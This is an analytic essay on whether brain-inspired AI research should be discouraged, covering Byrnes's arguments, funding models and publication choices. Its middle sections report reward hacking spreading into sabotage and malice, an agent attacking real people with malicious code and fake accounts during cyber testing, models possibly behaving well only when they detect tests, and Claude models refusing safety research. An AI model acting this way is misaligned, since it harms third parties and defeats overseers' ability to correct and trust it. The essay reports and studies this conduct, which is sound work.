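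Byrnes thinks computing power is a misleading measure of how much RL changes a model. In RL, a model may write for five minutes and receive a single verdict of right or wrong, whereas in pretraining it gets a correction on every token. The same hours of computing therefore change the network much less. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, estimates in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that it takes 10,000 times as much RL training to match the gain from letting a model think 100 times as long. He bases this on OpenAI's published results, and expects further increases in RL training to become impractical soon. Cost would then keep language models closer to imitation, even if safety concerns did not. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that the data are limited and that RL has probably become much more efficient since o1 and o3.

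### Misbehaviour in heavily trained models

If Byrnes is right about the downside of competence, language models should behave worse as RL rewards them for succeeding by improper means. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested something close to this in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025). They gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as making the test program exit early and report success. They then trained it with RL on real tasks where those tricks worked.

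The model learned to cheat, as older RL agents had done in games. At the same point in training, it got worse on tests unrelated to cheating at programming. It cooperated with malicious users and reasoned about harmful goals. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. Ordinary safety training then made it behave well in conversation but left much of the misbehaviour in agentic tasks.

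When the training prompt said that cheating was acceptable in this setting, the model still cheated, but most of the spread to other malicious behaviour was prevented. A likely explanation is that human text links cheating with other kinds of bad character, and the permission breaks the link. If so, what the model learned from human text caused the harm to spread, but it also let the researchers prevent most of that spread by changing a sentence. An agent that had learned purely from reward wouldn't have absorbed that link from text, so the same change might have no effect on it. The experiment is good evidence that RL can damage a language model's character, although the researchers deliberately chose tasks that a model could cheat on.

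A more serious case came in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing several models' hacking ability by having each retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on and the models' cyber safeguards off. UK AISI's *Incident Report* says agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of those runs to its model Claude Mythos 5, which did 43 runs in total. eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* attributes two of the 19 separate unsanctioned actions to an OpenAI model.

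In the worst case, described in UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI says no real-world harm resulted. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree* reports that in some runs an agent chose a harmful route even though it had instructions for solving the challenge as intended.

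In the models' defence, nobody had told them to stay off the internet, and they might have thought the people they attacked were part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined this defence in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the scenario in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its reasons were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. UK AISI adds that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person didn't lower the rate of attack. Anthropic called the original conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

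A system that pursues its target by any available means sounds like Byrnes's ruthless planner. But we can't tell from the incident whether RL was the cause, because nobody ran a version of Mythos 5 without RL. The model had presumably also read many accounts of hackers doing such things, so some of the conduct could be imitation. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in other companies' models, which suggests that the problem isn't specific to one training run.

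Cases this bad also seem to be rare. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four others, in which Claude models gained access to real systems after being wrongly told that they had no internet connection. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. That result is less reassuring than the size of the search suggests, because most of the transcripts probably gave the model no opportunity to do anything similar, and Claude did part of the checking. An earlier test, described in Souly, Kirk and colleagues' *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, found no confirmed sabotage of safety research by four frontier models, though two Claude models often refused to take part in such research.

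Newer Claude models have behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested. The newer models' behavior counts against the idea that more capable language models must be more ruthless.

However, Anthropic and AISI disagree about the reason for the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum. It could be due to better training or to the newer models recognising that they were being tested. The same results could come from a model that behaves well only when watched, like Byrnes's prisoner who stays in his cell while the guards are watching, or from one that has really improved and is also good at recognising tests.

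Paul Christiano has long warned that AI trained with current methods could take over. One of his worries is that training rewards models for scoring well, which isn't the same as helping people. His concern is close to Byrnes's about planning agents, but he applies it to the AI that companies are already building. Byrnes told Liron he doubts language models could wipe out humanity and run the world by themselves. If Christiano is right, discouraging neuroscience-inspired research would not remove the nearer danger.

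### Either imitators or consequentialists

Byrnes doesn't think sticking to language models would lead to a safe superintelligence either. He argues in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* that if language models keep getting their abilities mainly from imitation, as he expects, they will never go far enough beyond human knowledge to reach ASI, and people will eventually get there with a different kind of AI. If someone does find a way to take language models that far, it will have to involve the full power of consequentialism, and the models will become ruthless too. In his view, ASI is ruthless in both cases unless somebody has found a way to prevent it.

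On this argument, language models are safer only while they fall short of ASI. Discouraging brain-like AI would therefore delay the dangerous system without providing a safe alternative.

Byrnes uses a thought experiment to argue that a language model would lose its restraint once it started learning from results. Someone could doubt this even while accepting that imitators can't get far beyond human knowledge. In the thought experiment, developers seal millions of language models in a box with a virtual world, wait the equivalent of thousands of years, and open it to see whether the models have invented new sciences, as humanity did. The models have no human text about those sciences to imitate, so they must generate ideas themselves, and some process has to decide which ideas to keep and train on. If the process ignores results, mistakes pile up and the models get worse. If it favours whatever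 works, their character depends more and more on what works, and the niceness from pretraining gets "diluted away".

One more hopeful commenter under the essay thought an AI that kept learning was over 50% likely to stay nice, provided its developers kept training its character as well. The commenter pointed out that people also learn from results all their lives, and that they interpret much of what happens to them in light of values they already hold, which often strengthens those values. Another commenter asked whether a model could imitate the way humans invent things. Human inventors pursue goals, but their social instincts restrain them, and a good enough imitation might include both the goals and the restraint.

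A simple calculation shows what the first commenter's proposal needs. Let h be how human-like the model's aims are, from 0 to 1, and suppose each round of learning erodes 2% of what is left. With no upkeep, h falls to 0.13 after 100 rounds and 0.02 after 200, as Byrnes predicts. Now suppose character training restores 8% of whatever is missing in each round. Then h stops falling when losses equal gains:

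0.02h = 0.08(1 − h)

This gives h = 0.8, no matter how many rounds follow. In general, if learning erodes a fraction d and character training restores a fraction c, h settles at c/(c + d).

So dilution doesn't have to end in complete ruthlessness. But the numbers are invented, and the model assumes that c stays the same as the AI becomes more capable. Byrnes's argument about punishment gives a reason to doubt this, because character training rewards answers that look good to a judge, and a more capable AI may satisfy the judge without keeping the aims. Aims that are 80% human-like might also leave out something essential.

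The comparison with people also has a weakness. On Byrnes's account of the brain, the reward function that produces human kindness is separate from the part that learns, so a lifetime of learning can't simply overwrite it. A language model's restraint, however, is in the same parameters that further training changes. Developers would have to keep restoring it or build an equivalent of the brain's fixed drives.

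Byrnes also doubts that models can learn the process of invention by imitation. He thinks a language model can imitate a person, Joe, as he is today or as he is after a month of studying a branch of mathematics, but can't imitate how Joe changed over that month well enough to learn a subject nobody has written about. His reply is about what language models can do, and doesn't show that a model able to imitate inventors would be ruthless.

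The case for human-like aims often rests on the idea of a persona. On this view, a base model can play many characters, and later training selects one, such as the helpful Claude. *I’m Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* explains how a persona might restrain a planner. Suppose a robot running Claude wants to make coffee and a baby is between it and the coffee machine. A friendly persona won't suggest kicking the baby out of the way. If the idea comes up anyway, the persona will reject it when comparing the results of different plans. This would work like the Spanish tutor's scruple against tampering.

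The essay is nonetheless pessimistic. No text shows how a kind superintelligence behaves, so a model made superintelligent by RL would have to extrapolate while being rewarded for solving programming and mathematics problems. That is very unlike how people grow up and reflect on their values. The essay concludes that the model wouldn't share the values people would reach if they became superintelligent themselves.

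Commenters on the essay found two weak points. First, people who enhanced their own intelligence would have no kind superintelligence to copy either, so the problem isn't special to language models. Second, the motives that developers had reinforced all along would probably persist as a model became superintelligent, so it wouldn't suddenly have to guess how a superintelligence behaves. The commenter who made the second point still saw a danger, since developers might have reinforced a character that would act virtuous only until it was powerful enough to stop. Another commenter suggested that developers needn't align a superintelligence directly if they could first build trustworthy AI researchers of about human ability. That would be a good use of the time while language models are still mostly imitators, if developers can tell a trustworthy model from one that behaves well because it recognises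 tests.

### A test that would compare them directly

None of the experiments described here gave a planning agent and a language model the same safety test. The evidence about planners comes largely from games, and the evidence about language models from conversation, programming and hacking. These results therefore don't show whether a planner of similar ability would have had more or fewer than nine bad runs out of 43.

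A toy problem that Liron attributes to the programmer Jaan Tallinn could serve as a common test. A robot moves around a grid and scores points by pushing boxes to a finish line, while a human holds a remote control with a stop button. Even a very simple search finds that running over the human raises the score, because nobody can then stop the robot. Researchers could give this problem to a planner that learns its own world model, to a language model before any RL, and to the same language model after RL on the game's score, and count how often each one runs over the human.

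If RL made the language model as dangerous as the planner, then what it had learned from human text would offer little protection once it was trained on reward. If the language model kept avoiding the human even when this lowered its score, that would be weak evidence for the optimists, because its training data includes many stories about robots that run people over and it might recognise the test. Researchers could disguise the problem by renaming the robot, the human and the button, but then the model might not identify the human as someone to protect.

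## Whether brain-like algorithms would arrive anyway

Even if brain-like planners are more dangerous than language models, discouraging research on them helps only if it changes what people build or when they build it. It would achieve little if language models became superintelligent first, or if engineers who never studied the brain found the same algorithms just as soon. Byrnes expects language models to fall short. He also expects somebody to find the missing algorithms eventually, and his definition of brain-like AGI includes algorithms that people reinvent rather than copy from the brain.

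### A century in a sealed box

Byrnes used the thought experiment of sealing language models in a box to argue that they would lose their restraint if they had to learn from results. But he doubts they could learn this way at all. In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (Byrnes, 2026), he imagines sealing up a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's phrase for future AI, and opening it after the equivalent of 100 years. Human geniuses would have developed new sciences and schools of philosophy. He thinks language models as we know them couldn't, though he allows that future ones might match what the humans would do in the first minute.

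He distinguishes keeping track of information from building knowledge. Suppose an adult from 30,000 BC had a database of a thousand textbooks and tried to design a cheaper lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. This person might look up a rule about safe laser pulses but wouldn't know what a laser or a pulse was. Learning that would take years of study, which would change the person's brain. A language model can save notes and look things up, but its parameters stay the same.

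Byrnes proposes removing linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices, and everything that depends on it from a model's training data. The model would then get linear algebra textbooks in its prompt and face hard questions that go beyond them. He predicts that it would fail, though nobody had run the experiment when he wrote.

His reason is that a transformer produces each token by passing the text through a fixed number of layers, and each layer can use only the results of the layers below. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires understanding matrices. A model with none of this knowledge in its parameters would have to work through the whole chain in one pass, write a token, and then do it again for the next token.

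One commenter objected that writing removes this limit. When a model writes down a conclusion from its top layers, its bottom layers can use it on the next pass, so a chain of reasoning can be far longer than the stack of layers. Reinforcement learning could also teach a model to write explanations that suit it. Byrnes answered that such an explanation is like another page of a textbook, and that no textbook could explain eigenvectors to a newcomer in a single pass. The commenter agreed that current models would fail the experiment but thought near-future ones might pass. Neither had data. A good test would be fairly easy to describe to an AI company but expensive to run.

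If notes aren't enough, the models in the box would have to update their own parameters. Byrnes argues that they couldn't have learned how to do this by imitation. Suppose a transformer watches another program learn the video game Breakout over a million steps, from random play to expertise, and developers then freeze the transformer's parameters. To go on learning as the other program did, the transformer would have to simulate a million parameter changes without changing its own parameters. He thinks this is impossible in practice, so a programmer would have to write a real learning algorithm and run it. Another commenter pointed to recent work by the company Sakana, in which one network reads a document and instantly writes parameter updates for another. Byrnes thought it clever but didn't count it as the kind of learning he means.

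He says this argument alone doesn't prove that language models can't reach superintelligence, because someone could add a learning algorithm to one. But he expects a different kind of AI to get there first.

### What AI discovered in 2026

In an earlier essay, *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, Byrnes wrote that AI hadn't yet proved a long-standing mathematical conjecture by itself, but joked that he hadn't checked the news for several hours. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns where a certain function equals zero, which determines how accurately mathematicians can estimate the number of primes below a given number.

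The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. A day later, the volunteers who maintain Lean's mathematical library confirmed in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the code proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several independently written checkers accepted the proof.

*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) lists other results from the preceding six months: OpenAI solved a well-known problem of Paul Erdős in May and the Navier-Stokes problem in September, and hundreds of further results followed in October. AI also produced new algorithms in 2026, including one that computer scientists had sought for decades, which finds the cheapest way to connect a network.

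Few people expected this. According to Williams, the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. Skilled forecasters gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year. The surprise is a reason to be wary of confident claims about what language models can't do, including Byrnes's. He answers "absolutely not" when he asks whether a model could understand and build on a new science from a textbook in its prompt.

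The proof doesn't settle the sealed-box question, partly because the work took months of expert guidance. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge chose the direction of the search, starting with a simpler case, and that Claude supplied a key idea near the end. OpenAI's October results needed much less guidance, since most of them came from a single prompt, as Torres (2026) notes in the news digest *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*.

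It is also unclear how many new concepts the proof contains. In March, Byrnes wrote that language models are very good at using ideas from their training data but bad at inventing new ones and building on them. According to Torres, the number theorist Filippo Nuccio thinks the proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, as we would expect from an extraordinarily well-read mathematician who combines known ideas. But Tao had said in March that the problem would probably require either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant fields.

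Nobody can yet say which of these it was. Alpöge tried to produce a written version of the proof, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (quoted in Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). If mathematicians find that Claude introduced new concepts early in the proof and relied on them throughout, Byrnes's prediction will have failed in the field where he made it.

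### How much depends on a checker

*"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* gives the main reason to doubt that success in mathematics will carry over to other fields. Byrnes argues that open-ended progress requires people or machines to generate ideas, select the good ones and accumulate them for later work to build on. In formal mathematics, the proof checker Lean does the selecting perfectly. Nothing comparable exists for law, moral philosophy, military strategy or running a business. Humans built mathematics without Lean by using what Byrnes calls discernment, the ability to judge whether ideas fit together and make sense. They use it in every other field too, and it improves with practice.

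Selection matters because small error rates compound over many steps. Suppose a new science requires 10,000 steps, each building on the one before, and a model gets each step right 99.9% of the time. Without checking, the chance that every step is right is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.005%. If a perfect checker rejects every bad step and the model tries again, it will finish all 10,000 steps in about 10,010 attempts.

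The checker doesn't have to be perfect, though. One that catches 90% of the mistakes raises the chance of a sound chain to 37%, and one that catches 99% raises it to 90%. So language models might not need an equivalent of Lean for philosophy if their own judgement became good enough. Real science is more forgiving than this calculation, because scientists often discover old mistakes later. The calculation also assumes that the checker's failures are independent, but a million copies of one model would tend to miss the same mistakes.

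Byrnes said that language models had no way to accumulate judgement, because a model that notices a mistake doesn't permanently correct what it knows. He did not claim that they have no judgement at all. Lean partly solves this problem in mathematics. Once a model has proved a lemma, it stays in the library, and the model can use it later without understanding the proof again. Something like this presumably explains how Claude could work on a proof far too long for it to read at once.

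The record has therefore weakened his claim a good deal in formal mathematics. It would no longer be very surprising if models with access only to the proof checker Lean kept proving important theorems for years, though they might judge poorly which theorems were worth proving. The record provides much less evidence about fields without a checker. Williams thinks we might live in a world where AI can solve the hardest mathematical problems but struggles to plan a wedding.

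Measurements of longer tasks could help settle this. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that public models could complete, half the time, tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours, and that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. A century of full-time work is about 200,000 hours, so at that rate models would reach it after 13 doublings, in just under four years.

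Byrnes responds to such extrapolations by arguing that a model can finish an eight-hour programming task without learning anything new, because it has read about as much code as a person could read in a hundred years without sleeping. If he is right, the trend should slow when tasks become long enough to require concepts that nobody has written down. If it continues well past that point, his case for a new paradigm will be much weaker. However, METR's longest tasks have checkable answers, so even a continued trend might not show that models can do the work he considers hardest.

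### What neuroscience has given AI

If Byrnes is right that language models fall short, the value of discouraging neuroscience-inspired AI research depends on whether researchers could find the next approach without studying the brain.

Neuroscience has contributed to computing and AI in the past. The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* notes that John von Neumann's 1945 design for the modern digital computer cites only one paper, McCulloch and Pitts's model of the neuron. The essay also credits neuroscience with convolutional networks and with dropout, a training method that switches off units at random, much as real synapses sometimes fail to transmit.

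But the essay argues that the two fields diverged in 2017 with the transformer. Until then, many researchers expected progress in language to come from recurrent networks, in which activity feeds back into the network over time, as it does in the brain. The transformer has no such feedback. It labels each word with its position and compares all the words with each other at once. Most artificial networks multiply activities by connection strengths, but the transformer's attention mechanism also multiplies one set of activities by another, which would be awkward for real neurons to do.

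In 2022, many prominent researchers still thought AI needed neuroscience. Zador, Richards and colleagues, including Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern deep learning, called it an important driver of progress in *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence* and urged more investment in NeuroAI to accelerate AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT the following month, and companies have since made great progress mainly by enlarging transformers and training them in new ways. The 2022 paper could still be right, because it was about what AI would need later. People who want to discourage NeuroAI research should hope that it is less useful than its enthusiasts think, but in that case discouraging it would achieve little.

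More recent assessments are more modest. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026) describes how neuroscience and AI diverged. It is an interview with David Sussillo, a computational neuroscientist who has spent almost two decades at Google Brain and Meta and who co-wrote the 2022 paper. The introduction suggests that AI may help neuroscience in the short term, while neuroscience may still produce useful insights for AI in the long term. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) similarly reports that researchers in both fields think they can learn from comparing brains with AI systems.

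AI has also influenced neuroscience. The best example is learning from reward prediction errors, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto worked out in the 1980s, drawing partly on psychologists' theories of how animals learn. In the 1990s, neuroscientists recognised the same error signal in recordings of dopamine neurons. AI researchers therefore had one of the brain's learning rules before anyone found it in a brain. Someone could likewise work out the cortex's algorithm before neuroscientists find it, especially if Byrnes is right that it is a version of model-based reinforcement learning, which many AI researchers already study.

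The history of AI is a weaker guide to its future than it looks, because transformers succeeded at predicting text, where engineers had plenty of data and could measure progress easily. The brain is the only known system that learns for decades and invents whole sciences, so it may be a more useful example for those abilities than it was for language.

### AI as the inventor of its successor

Language models might also discover the algorithm that replaces them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that the methods behind the proof should work for anything people can definitely test, including making AI better at making AI. A learning algorithm is easy to test, at least on a small scale, because a researcher can run it and measure how quickly it learns unfamiliar games.

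A language model could therefore fail the sealed-box test and still write a program that passes it. METR found that models usually match or beat skilled people on its coding and optimisation tasks, which makes this more plausible. The commenter who argued with Byrnes about linear algebra added that much AI research needs little new understanding, because the concepts already exist in statistics, machine learning and computer science.

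One obstacle Byrnes notes is that blind search over learning algorithms takes so much computation that even ambitious attempts have chosen among only about 10³⁰ options. Specifying one of those takes about 100 bits, and a learning algorithm's source code contains far more information than that. Language models wouldn't search blindly, however, because they have been trained on existing machine learning and neuroscience papers. Published brain research could therefore speed them up even if no human engineer read it.

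Whether the resulting agent cares about people is harder to test. An automated researcher that was good at improving anything measurable would therefore improve the agent's learning algorithm much faster than its drives, which is the order of discovery Byrnes fears.

The following calculation shows how much these other routes matter. Suppose engineers working without neuroscience would find a brain-like algorithm at a rate of a per year, and neuroscientists would find it at a rate of b per year. If both rates stay constant, the expected wait is:

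1/(a + b)

If engineers' rate of discovery, a, is 0.10 per year and neuroscience's, b, is 0.02, the expected wait is 8.3 years. Stopping all the neuroscience would lengthen it by 1.7 years, to 10. If AI then doubled the engineers' rate to 0.20, stopping the neuroscience would add only about five months. But if neuroscience were the main route, with a at 0.02 and b at 0.10, stopping it would lengthen the wait from 8.3 years to 50.

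These rates are invented. The formula also treats the two routes as separate, but engineers read neuroscience papers, so stopping the research would somewhat lower the engineering rate, *a*, as well. The record since 2017 suggests that engineering is the faster route, and the growing use of AI in research is likely to widen the gap. Discouragement might still delay brain-like algorithms, but probably not by decades.

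### The organisations already trying

Two well-funded organisations are betting that AI developers can learn from the brain. One of them, Flourish, was founded in 2025 by the neuroscientist Thomas Reardon and a former Amazon executive. It raised $500 million in June 2026 at a valuation of $2.5 billion. Deutscher reports that Jeff Bezos supplied about a fifth of the money and that GV, which belongs to Google's parent company, also invested. Flourish says a graphics card uses about 30 times as much energy as the brain to process information, and hopes to cut the card's energy use by more than a factor of ten. It is setting up a laboratory with electron microscopes to study cortical columns, which many neuroscientists regard as the repeated units of the cortex.

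The company expects a breakthrough within five years, and before then it plans to put a model that learns continuously on consumer devices. Deutscher's account of its plans covers efficiency and continual learning but not safety. Research on saving energy might still carry risk, because a laboratory that works out how the cortex computes with so little energy might also work out how it learns.

The Astera Institute has promised even more money and says more about safety. Astera (2025) announced over $600 million over a decade for a neuroscience programme under Doris Tsao, known for her work on how the brain recognises faces. Her team will record neural activity on a large scale, then try to write patterns into the brain to test whether it builds perceptions out of reusable parts. Two months later, in *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort*, McCaleb (2026) announced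 over $1 billion for brain-inspired AGI over the next decade. He didn't say whether this included the earlier sum.

Jed McCaleb, Astera's co-founder, gives safety as one of his reasons. He writes that nobody knows how to keep the goals of current AI systems aligned with human values when circumstances change, or how to interpret their decisions reliably. He hopes systems based on biological principles will be more naturally aligned with how humans think and perceive.

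According to Byrnes, an AI could perceive the world just as we do and still not care about the people in it. The work McCaleb describes includes continual learning, long-range planning, memory and working out which actions earned a reward. These are all parts of the learner, and neither announcement describes any research on innate social drives. George's team would therefore be working on much of what Byrnes would like people to postpone.

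Byrnes describes himself in his online profile as a research fellow at Astera. Astera has therefore supported his safety research while also paying for the kind of capability research he wants to delay. This makes it harder to dismiss his warnings as self-interested. It also suggests that discouraging such research would be difficult, since even an organisation that takes his work seriously enough to support it still funds that research.

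Astera also plans to share its neuroscience results, and says it will do so outside traditional journals to release them faster. McCaleb believes that work across the whole field serves progress on AGI better than "locking insights away". If the programme discovered how the cortex learns, every AI company could use the discovery, including those that had never funded neuroscience.

Together the two organisations may spend about $200 million a year, assuming Astera spreads its $1 billion over ten years and Flourish spreads its $500 million over five. That is more than the roughly $150 million a year that Byrnes's series cites for all AGI safety research.

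Other companies are trying to build planning agents without running a neuroscience laboratory. LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence, which builds world models. His published plan for making agents safe is to give them fixed drives, as described in his 2022 design. David Silver, at Ineffable Intelligence, expects agents to change course when they notice they are upsetting people. *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* cites Byrnes's critiques of both plans to explain why the obvious safeguards would fail.

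Neither company depends on new discoveries about the brain, so both could continue if Flourish and Astera closed. LeCun's design already includes the world model, planner and critic that Byrnes attributes to the brain, and Silver's agents would learn from reward as animals do. If either company succeeded, it would have to work out what to put in the reward function, even if nobody called its system brain-like.

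## What follows for funding and publication

The foundation considering the cortex proposal can't wait for researchers to settle these disputes, because the applicants want an answer. It can work out which disagreements would change its decision, and how much that decision matters if someone else may discover the same algorithm anyway.

### A simple model of a grant

Suppose a grant brings forward the understanding of the brain's learning algorithms by L months and the understanding of its drives by S months. Each month on the learner has a cost c, because alignment researchers lose a month of preparation and because people may have the learner for longer before they know how to make it kind. Each month on the drives has a benefit b. Some of this progress would have happened without the grant, since another funder or laboratory would have stepped in. If k is the fraction that would not have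 happened otherwise, the grant is worth:

k(bS − cL)

All the numbers here are invented. Let b be 2 points and c be 3. c is higher because Byrnes would count it as a loss if a grant advanced both kinds of understanding equally. The foundation compares the cortex proposal with a map of the hypothalamus and with a tool that uses neuroscience methods to inspect an AI agent's plans. The tool would teach people little about human drives, so its S stands for an equally valuable amount of progress in reading an agent's motives.

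| Project | L (months) | S (months) | k | Value (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working out how the cortex learns | 4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | −1.1 |
| Mapping the hypothalamus | 1 | 4 | 0.5 | +2.5 |
| Building the inspection tool | 1 | 2 | 0.3 | +0.3 |

A higher S is unlikely to make the cortex project come out positive, because S would have to rise from half a month to more than six months. But the project would come out positive if c were below 0.25, and some people would give c a negative value. McCaleb argues in QOSHE's *This Crypto Billionaire Wants To Use The Human Brain As A Blueprint* (2026), a copy of a Forbes article, that people would have a better chance of understanding an AI that worked more like a brain. If he is right, progress on the learner could make the world safer. Whether the project comes out positive therefore depends on whether brain-like agents would be ruthless, and better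 estimates of L or k won't answer that question.

The sign for the map depends on narrower assumptions. It turns negative if b is below 0.75 or if L is more than about 2.7 months, which could happen if images of whole brains also helped people understand the cortex. Byrnes gives a reason to think b may be low. In *My AGI safety research* (2025), he writes that after publishing his theory of social instincts he sensed diminishing returns from more neuroscience, so he spent the next year on the alignment problem directly. He still gives research on social instincts five stars, but in an interview he wondered whether his rough outline might already be enough. A better map is worth less if engineers' main difficulty is deciding what to do with the drives they already understand.

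The inspection tool's sign is the easiest to reverse, since L has to rise only from 1 month to 1.4. A tool that shows what an agent is planning can also help developers find out why the agent plans badly.

Changing k can't reverse any of these signs, but it can make the effects too small to matter. If k for the cortex project were 0.01, refusing it would save about a tenth of a point, and the foundation might as well judge it on scientific merit. Even at 0.1, refusing it saves only 1.1 points. If the map costs the same, spending the money there instead gains another 2.5 points. So a foundation that agrees with Byrnes may do more good by funding projects like the map than by refusing projects like the cortex one.

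The model uses the same k for both kinds of progress, but k may differ between them. Suppose obesity researchers would soon have traced most of the same hypothalamic circuits, so that only a tenth of the map's progress on drives depends on the grant, while half of its progress on the cortex does. The map is then worth 0.1 × 8 − 0.5 × 3, or −0.7. A funder should therefore find out who else would pay for each part of a project, not only whether the project as a whole has other backers.

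A small grant would probably make the most difference in alignment research unrelated to language models. Byrnes estimates that this research gets well under 1% of the roughly $150 million a year spent on AGI safety. That is less than $1.5 million, under a hundredth of what Astera and Flourish may be spending each year. Companies are unlikely to fill the gap, since Byrnes doubts they will ever face immediate commercial pressure to do the most important alignment research. However, he thinks people with good ideas in this area already have a decent chance of getting funded. If so, the field is short of people as well as grants, and a funder might achieve more by paying for someone's first year in it than by enlarging an existing project.

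### What each position recommends

The four positions lead to different advice. Some entries below are inferences, because few people who hold these positions have written advice for funders.

| Position | Philanthropist | Neuroscientist | Company founder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-like agents would be ruthless by default | Fund reward design and safety tests, not better learners | Leave the details of cortical learning alone | Don't build an open-ended planner until someone knows what to reward |
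| Brain-like designs make human values easier to reach | Fund brain-inspired safety methods | Help engineers copy the useful properties of brains | Build human-like drives along with the learner |
| Researchers should study the drives first | Fund maps of the hypothalamus and brainstem | Work on how the brain computes rewards | Pay for work on drives before work on the learner |
| Emulation research does more harm than good | Refuse emulation projects, even those meant to help safety | Avoid building accurate models of how neurons learn | Don't start an emulation company |

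The Foresight Institute's funding follows the second row. The institute invites proposals to fine-tune AI on brain data, to build "lo-fi" emulations that capture some human thinking without copying the brain's full structure, and to design chips with functions such as empathy. It hopes this will ground AI in human-like thinking instead of alien reasoning. Under the grant model, these projects differ greatly. Fine-tuning a language model on brain scans probably reveals little about how brains learn, so L is small. A lo-fi emulation is close to what Benson-Tilsen means by a partial one, and he would expect AI companies to use it. A funder who likes the general aim could still support the fine-tuning and turn down the emulation.

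A neuroscientist who accepts the first or third row could run an experiment that Byrnes described in an interview. He predicts that laughter depends on a group of cells, probably in the hypothalamus, that fire only when they receive two signals together, one linked to bodily arousal and one to the calming branch of the nervous system. Researchers have found the brainstem cells that produce the movements of laughter. They could inject a tracer there that travels backwards along incoming connections, then check whether any of the cells it reaches receive both signals. A positive result would show how an innate circuit computes a social reaction, but would give almost no information about how the cortex learns.

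Medical grants could pay for experiments like this, because the hypothalamus is important in obesity and mood disorders, but they are less suitable for theoretical work on AGI. Byrnes once looked for projects that would satisfy a conventional funder and also help with AGI safety, and found the compromise much worse than people had warned him. He thinks that blogging in his spare time, around a job and two young children, did far more good than working full time on the best compromise would have done. Astera might be a better place to apply. McCaleb has invited applications to a residency for early-stage projects that other funders might overlook, and a proposal on social drives would fill an obvious gap in Astera's programmes.

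A founder mainly needs to decide when to stop. Byrnes (2025) estimates in *Foom & Doom 1* that once a brain-like AI does anything that looks like a step towards AGI, reaching superintelligence will take only 0 to 30 more person-years of research. According to QOSHE, George hopes to have 30 researchers at Astera this year, and a group that size does 30 person-years of work in a year. A founder who planned to start safety work once the system became impressive could run out of time before hiring anyone for it.

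The estimate is a guess, and by Byrnes's own count more than 95% of people in AI safety expect a smoother path through language models. But a founder can prepare for it with little effort, by writing down in advance which results would make the company stop enlarging the system and who has the power to enforce that. This would not satisfy Benson-Tilsen, who has little faith in good people doing dangerous research because others can take their results, whatever they intended.

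### What to publish

Once a project succeeds, its researchers have to decide who can see the results. They could publish everything, withhold selected parts, publish after a delay, or keep the whole project secret.

Byrnes chooses not to publish some of his ideas about the brain. In a discussion under the first part of his introductory series, he said he hopes the details of the cortex's algorithm will be the very last thing people figure out about the brain. He promised to set a good example by talking about them as little as he could get away with, and admitted he hadn't always done so. He told another reader that he had opinions about what a particular layer of cortical neurons computes, but wouldn't blog about them "on the off chance that I'm actually right".

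He publishes his work on rewards and drives freely, since future programmers can't use a reward function that its inventor kept secret. *My AGI safety research* describes these programmers, his intended readers, as having a working brain-like learner and a slot in their code labelled "reward function". He hopes that when trial and error with rewards becomes too dangerous, they will search the literature and find clear explanations and workable ideas.

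Astera has chosen openness for its research on the brain and on AI. QOSHE compares this with the early years of OpenAI, which abandoned openness because it needed capital and faced competition. A laboratory can publish freely while its results have little commercial value, then stop when they become valuable. Outsiders would then have the early ideas but no way to check what the laboratory is building. A philanthropic laboratory is under less pressure to stop publishing. Startups, by contrast, have to worry about the next fundraising round and the demonstration that will secure it, George says.

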